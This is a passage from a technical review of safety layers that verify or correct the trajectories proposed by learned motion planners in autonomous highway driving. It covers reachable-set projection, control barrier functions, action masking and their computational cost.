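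### From the reachable set to a driving corridor

Wang and Althoff applied projection to whole trajectories on highways. Their network proposes a new two-second trajectory every 0.4 seconds. Each proposal consists of 100 numbers, two control inputs for each of 50 time steps.

The layer first predicts the areas that other vehicles could occupy, using the three abstractions described earlier. It then computes the ego vehicle's reachable set step by step. At each step, it works out which positions and speeds the car could reach from those of the previous step, and removes the positions that overlap a predicted area or the edge of the road. The remaining positions form the drivable area for that step.

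The drivable area is often split into separate pieces. Behind a slow truck, for example, one piece may lie in the truck's lane and another in the lane to the left. The program records which pieces the car can reach from each piece, and follows these links to find driving corridors, which are chains of connected pieces, one for each time step. It keeps only corridors that end in the invariably safe set, and first tries those that end closest to the sideways position the network proposed.

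The program derives corridors from the road and the current traffic, so no engineer has to think of them in advance. Corridors still resemble the items on a fixed list, since "stay behind the truck" and "pass on the left" are different corridors, but within each one the car can move in any way its dynamics and the other constraints allow.

### The program that corrects the inputs

Within a corridor, the layer looks for the safe inputs closest to the proposed ones:

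minimize the sum of ‖u_k − u_RL,k‖² over all steps k from 0 to f − 1,

subject to

- x_{k+1} = A_k·x_k + b_k·u_k (the car's equations of motion),
- x_{k+1} ∈ X_ti and u_k ∈ U_ti (the car's physical limits),
- x_{k+1} ∈ X_tv,k+1 (the driving corridor at that moment),
- x_f ∈ X_iss (the invariably safe set at the end).

Here u_RL,k is the input the network proposed at step k, u_k is the corrected input, and x_k is the car's state. This is a quadratic program, a convex problem that minimizes a sum of squares subject to linear constraints.

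In one time step, the car's sideways movement is roughly proportional to its speed times the angle between its heading and the road. If one program planned both the speed and the angle, the equations of motion would contain a product of two unknowns and would not be linear. Wang and Althoff therefore solve a longitudinal program first, which fixes the speeds, and then a lateral program that plans the sideways motion. Pek and Althoff do the same for fail-safe trajectories.

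Between the two programs, the layer narrows the corridor to the pieces that contain the positions the car will reach along the road. It then uses these pieces to determine how far left or right the car may be at each moment.

The equations also assume that the car's heading stays within about 8 degrees of a reference path, usually the center line of its lane. Whatever inputs the network proposes, the layer turns them into motions that roughly follow this path. This suits highway driving, but the layer cannot produce a U-turn or a diagonal stop on the shoulder unless somebody supplies a reference path for that motion.

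The end condition requires more than a safe distance to the car ahead. If the ego vehicle changes lanes, it must also leave enough room for the car behind it in the new lane. While it straddles two lanes, it must keep the required distances in both. The ego vehicle must also be parallel to the lane after two seconds, because the safe-distance formula assumes that it can use all its grip for braking.

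If the program has no solution, for example because another driver has cut in illegally, the car continues along its previous solution. If it reaches the end of that solution without a new one, it brakes or accelerates as hard as it can, depending on whether the vehicle ahead or behind is too close, with no guarantee of safety.

### Why the layer changes some safe motions

The invariably safe set is not always convex, so the layer replaces it with a smaller set that is. The trouble comes from vehicles behind the ego vehicle. Suppose it wants to merge in front of a car traveling at 30 m/s, whose driver takes 0.3 seconds to react, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle's speed is v, the gap behind it must be at least

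30²/16 − v²/16 + 9 = 65.25 − v²/16 meters.

The minimum safe gap is 40.3 meters at 20 m/s, 26.2 meters at 25 m/s and 9 meters at 30 m/s. The set of safe states is therefore not convex, since in a convex set the midpoint between two safe states would also be safe. Halfway between the states at 20 and 30 m/s, the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s with a gap of 24.6 meters, which is 1.6 meters too short.

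Wang and Althoff draw a straight line through the two ends of the curve and shift it until it excludes every unsafe state. In this example, the shift is 1.6 meters, so the program requires a gap of 10.6 meters at 30 m/s although 9 meters would be enough. The shift grows with the square of the range of speeds the line covers. A line from 0 to 30 m/s would need a shift of 14 meters, which would raise the required gap at 30 m/s to 23 meters.

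In the highway recordings, the convex set kept on average 91.6% of the original set's area in the plane of position and speed. A general-purpose method for finding large convex regions kept 90.7%.

Other simplifications also exclude safe motions. The layer counts a state as safe only if braking can prevent a collision, so it rejects states where only swerving could. A slow lane change that would leave the vehicle at an angle to the road after two seconds violates the end condition, so the layer straightens the vehicle early. The split into two programs can exclude other safe motions, as in Pek and Althoff's method. Wang and Althoff accept that their program may find no safe behavior even when some exists.

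### Random inputs and trained networks

To test the layer, Wang and Althoff converted the highD recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each. As in the earlier lane-change study, the ego vehicle took the place of a recorded car and had to reach its destination. They first replaced the network with random numbers, which is about the worst planner possible.

| How the run ended | Share of scenarios |
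|---|---|
| No verified plan at the start (longitudinal) | 16.5% |
| No verified plan at the start (lateral) | 1.1% |
| Collision caused by another vehicle | 11.5% |
| Goal reached | 23.8% |
| Time ran out | 47.1% |

The ego vehicle caused no collisions and never left the road. Even with random inputs, the layer brought it to the goal in almost a quarter of the scenarios. The 11.5% rate of collisions caused by others is harder to interpret, because the recorded cars again do not react to the ego vehicle. Still, it shows how much legal safety relies on other drivers to avoid collisions.

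In about one scenario in six, the longitudinal program had no solution at the start. These starting states came from human drivers on real highways, so a system taking over from the drivers at that moment could not have verified a first plan. Some of these states may have been safe but outside the smaller convex set. The researchers removed these scenarios and used the other 2,352 for training and testing.

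During training with the layer, the network never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned much faster than one without the layer. A network controlling the same vehicle model without protection almost always crashed or left the road during the first third of its training, so it spent millions of steps learning little more than to avoid crashes. Wang and Althoff conclude that the layer did not impair the trained network's performance. They describe the method as suitable for arbitrary traffic situations, but these experiments covered only highways.

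### Correcting one step at a time

Control barrier functions are a simpler basis for projection. A control barrier function h is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. For a car following another, h can be the gap minus the safe distance. The method requires

ḣ ≥ −γ·h,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. If γ is 3 per second and the gap exceeds the safe distance by 10 meters, this excess may shrink by at most 30 meters per second. At an excess of 1 meter, it may shrink by 3 meters per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The car can therefore approach the edge of the safe set but not cross it.

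*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) applies this idea to a network that outputs a yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and an acceleration every 0.04 seconds. Because ḣ depends linearly on these two inputs, each safety rule becomes a linear constraint, and a small quadratic program finds the permitted pair closest to the network's output. The rules cover the cars ahead and behind, lane boundaries, the speed limit and tire grip. If the rules conflict, the program first relaxes the one about the car behind, so the ego vehicle must still avoid hitting that car but no longer has to keep the full safe distance.

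Wang tested the agents on highD scenarios and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other cars react to the ego vehicle. One version of the agent also received a penalty during training whenever the layer corrected it.

| Agent | Collisions, highD | Goals reached, highD | Collisions, SUMO | Goals reached, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Layer | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
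| Layer and penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |

Wang also ran the earlier three-option lane-change agent on the highD scenarios. It caused no collisions either, but reached only 85.7% of its goals, compared with 93.2% for the agent that could choose any yaw rate and acceleration. This is some of the most direct evidence that a planner can benefit from leaving the fixed list. Because the two systems differ in other ways, Krasowski and colleagues say in their survey only that the coarse choice of three actions could explain the gap. In SUMO, however, the layer kept the agent from reaching many of its goals, although the penalty recovered most of them.

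A fixed list of actions is still useful for some tasks. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) uses a finite set where high-level decisions matter most, because it makes the computation more efficient, and continuous actions where a vehicle needs its full range of inputs.

Wang and Althoff later compared control barrier functions with their own layer, using random actions and horizons from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The share of unsafe runs rose with the horizon for control barrier functions but stayed at zero for their layer. One reason is that the control barrier function method predicts only full braking by the cars ahead, not lane changes.

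But the researchers had to adapt the older method to long horizons themselves. Its constraints depend on the car's state, which is known only for the current step, so the researchers solved the program for one step, estimated the next state and repeated. The result shows that this extension is unsuitable for checking long trajectories. It is weak evidence against the original method, which corrects one input at a time and caused no collisions in Wang's tests.

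### Choosing only from a safe region

Masking continuous actions requires a description of the whole safe region and a way to keep the planner inside it. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a first version in their survey, which rescales the range of each input separately. This works only if the safe region is a box with the same center as the full range of actions. A car that must brake does not meet this condition, since its safe accelerations all lie at one end of the range.

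Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking to any convex region whose center and boundary a program can compute. Their ray mask moves each action along a straight line toward the center c of the safe region:

a_safe = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)·(a − c),

where λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the safe region and of the full range. Suppose a car can choose accelerations from −8 to 4 m/s², but only those from −8 to −2 are safe. The center of the safe region is −5. If the planner asks for 4, the mask returns −2. If it asks for −2, which was already safe, the mask returns −4.

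Unlike projection, the ray mask changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. A network trained with the mask can learn to compensate for this, because each safe action still corresponds to exactly one proposal. But adding the mask to a planner trained without it would distort many of its proposals.

Stolz and colleagues also present a generator mask and a distributional mask. With the generator mask, the network chooses how far to go from the center in each of several fixed directions. The distributional mask adjusts the probabilities as a mask for a list does, but drawing an action from the adjusted probabilities is slow. In a walking task with six inputs, training took about 170 times as long with the distributional mask as without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

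In a navigation task with one obstacle, where on average 70% of actions were safe, trained agents with masks received average total rewards between −20 and 19. Agents with random replacement received −60, and agents without protection received −71. In two tasks of steadying a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), only about a quarter of actions were safe, and masking did about as well as replacement.

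None of these tasks involved driving. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that most studies of masking either use non-driving simulators or apply fixed rules to driving regardless of the car's current state.

One difficulty for continuous masking in traffic is that the safe region may have separate parts, such as the two ways around a parked van, and a single convex region of safe actions cannot cover both. Stolz and colleagues list disjoint regions as a limitation of their method. Wang and Althoff handle this case by solving a separate convex problem for each corridor.

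The region is also hard to obtain. Stolz and colleagues call this a major challenge when the region differs from state to state. The region is an interval for a single acceleration, but it would have 100 dimensions for a whole two-second trajectory in Wang and Althoff's format. Projection needs only the constraints and one solution, not the region's center and boundary.

In *CAMEL* (2025), a language model suggests bounds for each action, and the agent trains partly with its actions masked to those bounds and partly without the mask, so that it doesn't rely too much on poor suggestions. But the bounds are based on which actions seem useful, not which are safe, so they cannot guarantee safety.

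### What a planner learns from being corrected

A planner in training gets misleading feedback when a safety layer changes its actions. Suppose a car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder to stay safe. If the planner proposes to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate, projection turns each proposal into braking at 3 m/s². The car moves the same way and earns the same reward each time, so the feedback doesn't show that braking at 2 m/s² was closer to safe than accelerating.

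*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing and analyzes how it affects training. Many learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the long-term reward of each action, and then adjust the planner toward actions with higher estimates. With aliasing, all unsafe actions that are corrected to the same safe action have the same value. If the critic learns these values accurately, its estimates don't vary across those unsafe actions, so they don't indicate how to adjust the planner toward safe ones.

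Engineers can instead build the projection into the planner as its last layer and calculate how the corrected action responds to changes in the proposal. But if a small change in the proposal leaves the corrected action unchanged, the calculated response is zero, and the planner again learns nothing.

Markgraf and colleagues compared both designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and managing a building's energy. For algorithms that always choose the same action in the same state, treating the projection as part of the environment worked better in all tasks except the pendulum. With suitable remedies, building it into the planner worked at least as well, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

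The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, such as

w·‖u − u_safe‖²,

where u is the proposal, u_safe is the corrected action, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Proposals farther from the safe set now cost more, so the planner can again tell them apart.

Training with a penalty made Wang's agents much safer once the layer was removed. Without the penalty, the agent collided in 29.3% of highD test scenarios and left the road in another 18.9%. With it, the agent collided in 4.3% and left the road in 0.3%, close to the agent that had never had a layer. But with the layer in place, the agent trained with the penalty reached fewer goals on the recordings, 88% instead of 93%. It may have learned to avoid safe motions that the layer nevertheless corrects.

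In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalty helped both replacement and projection. The researchers compared projection, box-shaped masking and replacement by a random safe action on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All the methods prevented safety violations. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Without the penalty, projection did much worse than replacement.

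Projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which may leave few safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can therefore leave the planner with almost no safe actions. Tiny numerical errors at the edge can also leave the optimization problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists, and suggest moving actions slightly inside the safe set instead of to its edge.

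This ranking may not carry over to traffic. The quadrotor's task was to hover in place, where a random safe action can help an agent explore. On a highway, such an action could be sudden braking. Masking also did poorly partly because it was restricted to boxes, and Stolz and colleagues found that a box often could not describe the quadrotor's safe actions well.

Oh and colleagues proved that a safety layer need not reduce a planner's final performance if the layer is a perfect filter, meaning that it changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. If an agent learns the best behavior with such a filter in place, it earns as much reward as the best agent that never leaves that set.

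The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so an agent with the filter can do whatever the best safe agent does. The agent cannot do better, because the filter allows only safe actions. The theorem also requires the filter to respond the same way whenever the system is in the same state.

Wang and Althoff's layer does not meet these conditions. Its set is smaller than the largest safe one, and when its program has no solution, the car's next motion depends on a previously stored plan. At best, the planner can learn to drive as well as the layer permits. If a safe merge lies outside the convex set, a more accurate set could make it available, but more training will not.

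## How much computation does the check take, and is it fast enough?

A car that plans 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds for each planning cycle. At 30 m/s, it travels 1.5 meters in that time. If perception and the learned planner run on the same processor, they use part of the 50 milliseconds. Pek and Althoff consider earlier online verification methods too slow for this rate and report that their own takes less than 40 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff's safety layer, which searches for the safe motion nearest to the proposal, takes 473 milliseconds on average.

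### What makes a check expensive

Every check needs a prediction of where other road users could be. Wang and Althoff state that the computing time for set-based prediction is linear in the number of road users and the number of time intervals, so ten cars take about twice as long as five. The prediction horizon affects computing time only through the number of intervals. A two-second horizon in steps of 0.04 seconds has 50 intervals, so it takes longer to compute than a five-second horizon in steps of 0.25 seconds, which has 20.

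Longer time steps save computing time but make the check reject more maneuvers that are close but safe, because the program treats every place a vehicle could cover during a step as occupied for the whole step. For a car at 30 m/s, the occupied area is 7.5 meters longer than the car with a 0.25-second step, but only 1.2 meters longer with a 0.04-second step. Althoff and Magdici recommend halving the steps only where occupied areas overlap, which limits the extra work to the moments when vehicles come near each other.

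The overlap test then needs one comparison for each road user in each time interval. With ten road users and 50 intervals, that makes 500 comparisons per trajectory.

Detailed vehicle models take far more computation. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2020) gives the time complexity of one algorithm for nonlinear systems as O(n⁵), where n is the number of variables in the vehicle's state. For large n, doubling the number of variables makes the computation take about 32 times as long. Safety layers therefore use small models where possible. Wang and Althoff compute the ego vehicle's reachable set with four variables: its position and speed along the road, and position and speed across it.

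A simpler model preserves the guarantee if it allows every motion the real car can make. The four-variable model meets this condition in theory, because it ignores the fact that braking and steering share the tires' limited grip and so allows motions the tires can't produce. Wang and Althoff add that engineers should compare such a model with recordings from the real vehicle to make sure it covers all of the vehicle's behavior.

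The amount of computation also depends on the set representation, the kind of shape the program uses to store a set. A box in six dimensions needs only 12 numbers, a center and a radius for each variable. More flexible shapes fit the true set better, but *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* puts the size of one such description at around 100,000 numbers for its vehicle system. It also helps if operations on a shape produce the same kind of shape, because the program can then continue with the result without converting or enlarging it. Wang and Althoff use polytopes, which have flat sides, because the intersection of two polytopes is also a polytope.

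Pek and Althoff use short straight lines in their optimization problem to approximate the curve of safe distance against speed. More lines fit the curve more closely, which lets the car use shorter gaps, but the problem then takes longer to solve.

### One proposal, a list, or the nearest safe motion

The layer needs to predict other traffic only once per cycle, however many motions of the ego vehicle it goes on to check.

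To verify a single proposal, Pek and Althoff also have to find the time-to-react and plan a fail-safe trajectory from there. They run the quicker tests first, starting with a short formula that checks whether braking alone would avoid every predicted area. If the car has to swerve, a solver plans its speeds, and the program then works out how far left and right the car could be at each moment. If these limits contradict each other at any moment, no swerve is possible at those speeds, so the program skips the second optimization, which plans the steering.

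The work grows with the number of trajectories checked. In the 2020 highway study by Krasowski and colleagues, the agent had only three normal actions, but the conventional planner sampled many trajectories for each. If it tried five durations, five final speeds and five sideways offsets, for example, it would generate 125 trajectories per action, or 375 in total. With ten road users and 50 intervals, testing all of them could take 187,500 comparisons, instead of 500 for a single trajectory. A layer that checks the actions in order of preference and stops at the first safe one, like the shield of Tran and colleagues, usually finishes much sooner, though in the worst case it has to check the whole list.

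A search for the nearest safe motion considers infinitely many candidates, so its computation time depends on the number of driving corridors and the size of the optimization problem rather than on the number of candidates. The next table breaks down the computation time of Wang and Althoff's layer.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Predict other traffic | 184.8 ms |
| Compute the invariably safe set | 42.5 ms |
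| Find corridors along the road | 107.4 ms |
| Find corridors across the road | 4.1 ms |
| Optimize the motion along the road | 44.0 ms |
| Optimize the motion across the road | 67.7 ms |
| Whole layer | 473.3 ms |

The listed steps add up to about 450 milliseconds, and the rest of the program takes the other 23. Computing the corridors and running the optimization together take 223 milliseconds, almost half the total. A layer that only accepts or rejects proposals could skip the corridors, but it would still need some optimization to prepare a fail-safe trajectory.

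Wang and Althoff had already reduced the computation. They left out evasive distances because these would require predicting traffic for the extra time a swerve takes, and the resulting safe region was no larger than the one from braking. They also wrote their own procedure for making the safe set convex, which took 2.2 milliseconds on average, compared with 186 milliseconds for a general-purpose method.

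### Measured times

| What was timed | Time | Horizon and step | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pek and Althoff, recorded city and country drives | 20.1 ms for prediction and 16.1 ms for the fail-safe planner (averages) | 5 s, 0.25 s | not stated |
| Pek and Althoff, three test-track maneuvers | 13, 26 and 23 ms | 5 s, 0.25 s | Intel i7-6900K in the car, slowed to 1.2 GHz |
| Wang and Althoff, simulated highway driving with random inputs | 473 ms (average) | 2 s, 0.04 s | server with an AMD EPYC 7742, 2.2 GHz |
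| Krasowski and colleagues, one training step on the highway | 5.46 s with the layer, 0.112 s without (averages) | 2.7 s plus braking | not stated |

Pek and Althoff's two averages add up to 36.2 milliseconds, which leaves about 14 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle. The test-track times are more practical evidence, because they were measured in the car, on a processor running at little more than a third of its normal speed, but each of those maneuvers involved only one obstacle. The averages come from denser traffic, which the researchers recorded and processed after the drives. In the drive they analyzed most closely, the program made 6,157 verification attempts, or only four or five a second if the drive lasted the average 23 minutes. The recordings show how long a check takes in real traffic, but they don't show a car replanning at 20 Hz in that traffic.

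Wang and Althoff's layer takes 473 milliseconds on average to process a trajectory, but their planner proposes a new one every 400 milliseconds, so in a real car the typical result would arrive too late. This did not affect the safety results, because a simulation can pause the traffic until the layer finishes. The researchers describe their software as modular code for quick prototyping and say that it would run faster with only the core C++ code and no Python interfaces, but they do not estimate by how much. The average would have to fall by at least 15% to keep up with the planner, and the layer would have to run almost ten times as fast to reach 20 Hz.

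Krasowski and colleagues' training steps with the layer were slower still, at 5.46 seconds each compared with 0.112 seconds without it. They attribute this mainly to generating and testing all possible trajectories instead of only the one for the selected action. They report that training with the layer took 16 times as much computing time, although each step took about 49 times as long. They do not explain the 16, but it probably refers to a whole training run, since agents with the layer needed one million steps and agents without it needed three million. If the steps ran one after another, a million of them with the layer would take 63 days. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that they need to optimize the code before anyone uses it in a real vehicle.

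These times do not show which method is fastest. A training step includes simulating the traffic and running the network as well as checking trajectories. Pek and Althoff's program verifies one given motion, whereas Wang and Althoff's searches for a new one. The processors and the number of road users also differ.

Both layers compute their predictions in much the same way, but the prediction took 20 milliseconds in Pek and Althoff's recordings and 185 milliseconds in Wang and Althoff's simulations, or about 1 and 3.7 milliseconds per interval. Wang and Althoff's finer time steps explain a factor of 2.5 of this difference. The remaining factor of 3.7 must come from differences in traffic, code and hardware. With 0.25-second steps, Wang and Althoff's two-second prediction would have eight intervals and might take about 30 milliseconds.

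### Why the average is the wrong number to rely on

A car that replans at 20 Hz makes 72,000 checks an hour and has 50 milliseconds for each one. If the average check takes 36 milliseconds but one in a hundred takes more than 50, 720 checks an hour finish late.

Those late results would probably be most common in dense traffic, where relying on an old plan is riskiest. Prediction takes longer when more road users are nearby. A crowded road can also split the free space into more corridors, and Wang and Althoff's layer tries these one at a time until it finds one with a solution.

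Engineers who build time-critical systems want to know the worst-case execution time, an upper limit that holds for every possible input. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) could not derive one for their safety check on a model car, as they explain in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Proving such a limit would require a detailed analysis of the program and everything it runs on. Their software used the Robot Operating System, a popular toolkit that passes messages between many separate programs, and there were too many possible execution times to explore. They instead report the longest time they observed, which is a rough substitute because a later run could take longer.

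### Choosing a corridor before planning in detail

One way to save time is to rule out most motions with a very simple model. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) describes the ego vehicle by two variables, its position along a lane and its speed. The program computes which combinations of position and speed the car could reach on each stretch of lane and removes those that other vehicles block. Lane changes link one lane's set to another's, which gives a tree of possible corridors. The program selects a corridor that requires few lane changes and stays close to the desired speed, then works backward from the goal to remove states from which the car could not reach it.

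The simple model would allow impossible lane changes, so the researchers use the tires' grip and the distance between the lanes to calculate the shortest time a lane change could take. For lanes 3.5 meters apart and a maximum acceleration of 8 m/s², this gives √(4·3.5/8) = 1.3 seconds. They also limit the speed in bends.

In tests on 2,000 recorded or constructed traffic scenarios, the program needed an average of 106 milliseconds for each second of planned trajectory on a desktop processor, an Intel i9-11900KF. One of the detailed planners combined with it chooses from 12,793 stored pieces of motion. On its own, this planner needed 4,570 milliseconds per second of trajectory and solved only 11% of the scenarios within the one-minute time limit. When the planner had a corridor to follow, the two programs together needed 302 milliseconds and solved 60%.

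Kochdumper and Bak call their program real-time capable because it plans one second of driving in much less than a second. This is a weaker requirement than finishing within a 50-millisecond cycle. In the driving simulator CARLA, they planned three seconds ahead every 0.3 seconds. Selecting the corridor took about 74 milliseconds per second of trajectory, or about 222 of the 300 milliseconds available for each plan.

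Selecting a corridor does not weaken the guarantee if the layer still checks the final trajectory. A poor corridor may leave the car without a solution, but it cannot cause the layer to accept an unsafe trajectory. Without that final check, the corridor does not ensure safety. Kochdumper and Bak also tried an optimization-based planner that followed a reference trajectory inside the corridor but had no collision constraints. It solved 91% of the scenarios, and in 7% it hit another vehicle or left the road.

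### Computing sets before the drive

The maneuver automaton of Heß and colleagues relies on reachable sets computed and stored before the drive. Each set covers a piece of motion from every permitted starting state. The sensors measure the car's actual starting state quite accurately, so most of the stored set is unnecessary, and the excess can make a safe motion appear to overlap with another vehicle.

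Kochdumper and colleagues narrow the stored reachable set without recomputing it. They label each starting state with parameters between −1 and 1 and keep these parameters in the calculation, which produces a formula for the reachable set in terms of the starting state. During the drive, the program inserts the measured state into the formula and obtains the much smaller set reachable from that state.

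Their first example is a simple oscillating system with two variables. The first variable may start anywhere between −1.2 and −0.8, and after one second its reachable values are

0.73 + 0.25·α₁ + 0.26·α₂ − 0.04·α₁² + 0.05·β₁,

where α₁ and α₂ describe the starting state and β₁ accounts for errors in the calculation. All three may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the variable could end up anywhere from 0.13 to 1.25. If the measured starting state corresponds to α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.4, the range shrinks to between 0.90 and 1.00.

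Because the error term β₁ stays in the formula at its full size, the narrowed set always contains every state the system could reach from the measured one, as Kochdumper and colleagues prove. Extracting the set takes O(n²) time, compared with O(n⁵) for a new computation. For large systems, doubling the number of variables therefore makes extraction take about four times as long, while a new computation takes about 32 times as long. For a car turning left at about 20 m/s, extraction took 0.06 seconds on a 2.9 GHz laptop-class processor, compared with 21.4 seconds for a new computation.

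Even 0.06 seconds is slightly longer than a 20 Hz cycle, which lasts 0.05 seconds, although the researchers used MATLAB, which is often slower than compiled code. The more important limitation is that the method needs a set computed in advance for each motion, and a learned planner that proposes arbitrary trajectories may propose one for which no set exists. The method therefore speeds up a planner with a library of motions more than a planner without one.

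### Hamilton–Jacobi tables

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can handle arbitrary motions using computation done in advance. Musau and colleagues describe it as a game in which a controller tries to keep the system safe while disturbances work against it. Another car's driver can take the place of the disturbance. For each combination of positions, speeds and headings, the method calculates whether the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision if the other driver does the worst thing possible. A program can store the answers in a table and look them up during the drive, which takes very little time. It can look up each state along a proposed trajectory, so the trajectory does not have to come from a list.

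The difficulty is the size of the table, which usually has one entry for each point on a grid. With 20 values per variable, a table for four variables has 160,000 entries and a table for seven has 1.28 billion. With 50 values per variable, the seven-variable table has about 780 billion entries and takes up about 3 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Each additional road user adds several variables and multiplies the size again, so a table is manageable for one other vehicle but not for a busy intersection.

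The guarantee carries over if the calculation is conservative between grid points and the game includes everything the other driver might do. Combining separate tables for several cars takes more care, because the ego vehicle may be able to avoid the car ahead by swerving left and the car on its left by staying in its lane, but it cannot do both. Musau and colleagues note that other researchers have run Hamilton–Jacobi methods on real hardware, but without strict guarantees about computing time.

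### Proofs in advance and a formula on the road

The single-lane shield of Prebet and colleagues relies on a proof completed before the drive. During the drive, a small program called a runtime monitor only evaluates the condition from that proof. In their toy example, the condition is p + T·v > 0, which takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison to check. The computing time hardly varies, so a worst-case limit is easy to find.

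This keeps the full guarantee. But people have to find a suitable condition and guide the proof, then do both again for new kinds of situations. A condition for arbitrary motion among several cars, pedestrians and lanes would be much harder to find than the one for a single lane.

The two approaches can be combined. Pek and Althoff use a formula for the safe distance. Earlier work proved that braking at this distance avoids a crash, so their program evaluates the formula in each cycle without repeating the proof.

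### Stopping when the time runs out

Gruber and Althoff's check is an anytime method, which produces a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. Musau and colleagues used a simpler version on one-tenth-scale F1/10 race cars and measured its timing in detail.

The program takes the current steering and throttle command and computes where the car could go in the next second. It first divides the second into ten steps and draws a box around the car's possible states during each step. If time remains, it halves the step length and starts again with 20 boxes, then 40, and so on. The boxes fit the car's possible motion more closely with each pass, so a command that appears unsafe in the first pass may turn out to be safe in the fourth.

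Every completed pass gives an over-approximation, so stopping early makes the verdict more cautious but not less reliable. The program must not stop in the middle of a pass, however, because it might not yet have compared all the boxes with the obstacles. Musau and colleagues therefore estimate how long the next pass will take by doubling the time of the last one, since the next has twice as many boxes, and adding a margin. If the estimate exceeds the remaining time, the program returns its current answer.

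The planner replanned at 20 Hz, and the check normally had 25 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle. The next table shows results at 1 m/s. The laptop ran a simulation, while the Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots, drove the real model car. Each row summarizes 30 one-minute runs, and the longest time is each run's maximum, averaged over the 30 runs.

| Computer | Time allowed | Mean time | Longest time | Late checks |
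|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 10 ms | 6.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 0.27% |
| Laptop | 25 ms | 14.9 ms | 28.4 ms | 2.83% |
| Jetson TX2 | 10 ms | 5.6 ms | 14.4 ms | 1.61% |
| Jetson TX2 | 25 ms | 9.4 ms | 31.6 ms | 0.03% |

In the last row, very few checks were late, but the longest took more than three times the mean. Check times also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 milliseconds. A low average time therefore doesn't rule out rare, long delays. The researchers ran the check on ordinary Linux, which may interrupt one program to run another. A real-time operating system would reduce such delays by giving urgent tasks priority and fixed time slots.

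The small computer had shorter mean times than the laptop because many of its passes ended early, not because it was faster. A pass ends as soon as the program finds a possible collision, which happened often because the real track was so narrow. Proving that a command is safe takes longer because the program has to compare every box.

These times are encouraging for full-sized cars, but the model car had an easier task. It could stop within one second from speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, so a one-second horizon was enough. A car in city traffic needs a horizon of several seconds, and boxes fit poorly over longer horizons. The program also modeled the other race cars as holding their speed and direction, so it did not have to predict many possible motions. The safety controller that took over after a failed check had not itself been proven safe, and the anytime calculation preserves a guarantee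 only if the rest of the system provides one.

### Replacing the calculation with a neural network

*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* trains a neural network to compute reachable sets and reports that this is more efficient than classical methods, without a substantial loss of accuracy. The network learns from many examples that conventional software computes beforehand with a precise but slow method. Its design follows BERT, a network originally built for processing language. It predicts the next reachable set from the current one and the possible control inputs. Its input is 16 numbers, a center and a radius for each of six state variables and two controls. To look further ahead, the program feeds each predicted set back into the network.

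High accuracy is not enough for a guarantee. Suppose another car could reach any point up to 10 meters ahead, but the network's set ends at 9.8 meters. A trajectory that crosses the car's path at 9.9 meters would pass the check even though a collision is possible. The next step then starts from a set that is already too small, so the error can grow. A conventional over-approximation may be less accurate, but its set is never too small.

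Engineers could restore the guarantee by proving an upper limit on the network's error and enlarging every predicted set by that amount. The proof would require analyzing the inside of a neural network, which online verification otherwise avoids. This network has far fewer inputs than an end-to-end driving system, but the proof would have to hold for every set the network might receive.

Other learned approximations have the same weakness. Musau and colleagues describe work by Allen and colleagues, who used methods such as linear regression to estimate reachable sets. Their approach cut computing times by a factor of roughly 10,000 but could give only statistical guarantees.

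A fast approximation of the check can still be useful for choosing which candidate to verify. If the planner produces 20 candidates, a network could pick the one most likely to pass, and the conventional program would then verify it. A wrong guess would waste time or lead to a rejection, but the car would execute only verified motions.

### When the verdict is late

In Pek and Althoff's design, a late verification result has the same effect as a rejection. Slow computation therefore does not make the car unsafe, but it can make the car brake unnecessarily.

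In the highway example, the ego vehicle could follow the proposal for 0.46 seconds before it had to switch to its fail-safe trajectory. In that time, the layer can try to verify a new proposal about nine times with a 50-millisecond cycle, but only once with a 400-millisecond cycle. If a check takes 473 milliseconds, the result arrives 13 milliseconds after the switch, and the car starts its emergency maneuver even if the driver ahead has done nothing unusual.

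A longer planning cycle would give the layer time to finish, but more proposals would fail. The prediction has to cover the delay between measuring the traffic and starting the new plan, so a longer delay makes the predicted areas larger from the start. A car that can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s² can deviate from its expected position by up to 1 centimeter in 50 milliseconds and up to 89 centimeters in 473 milliseconds.

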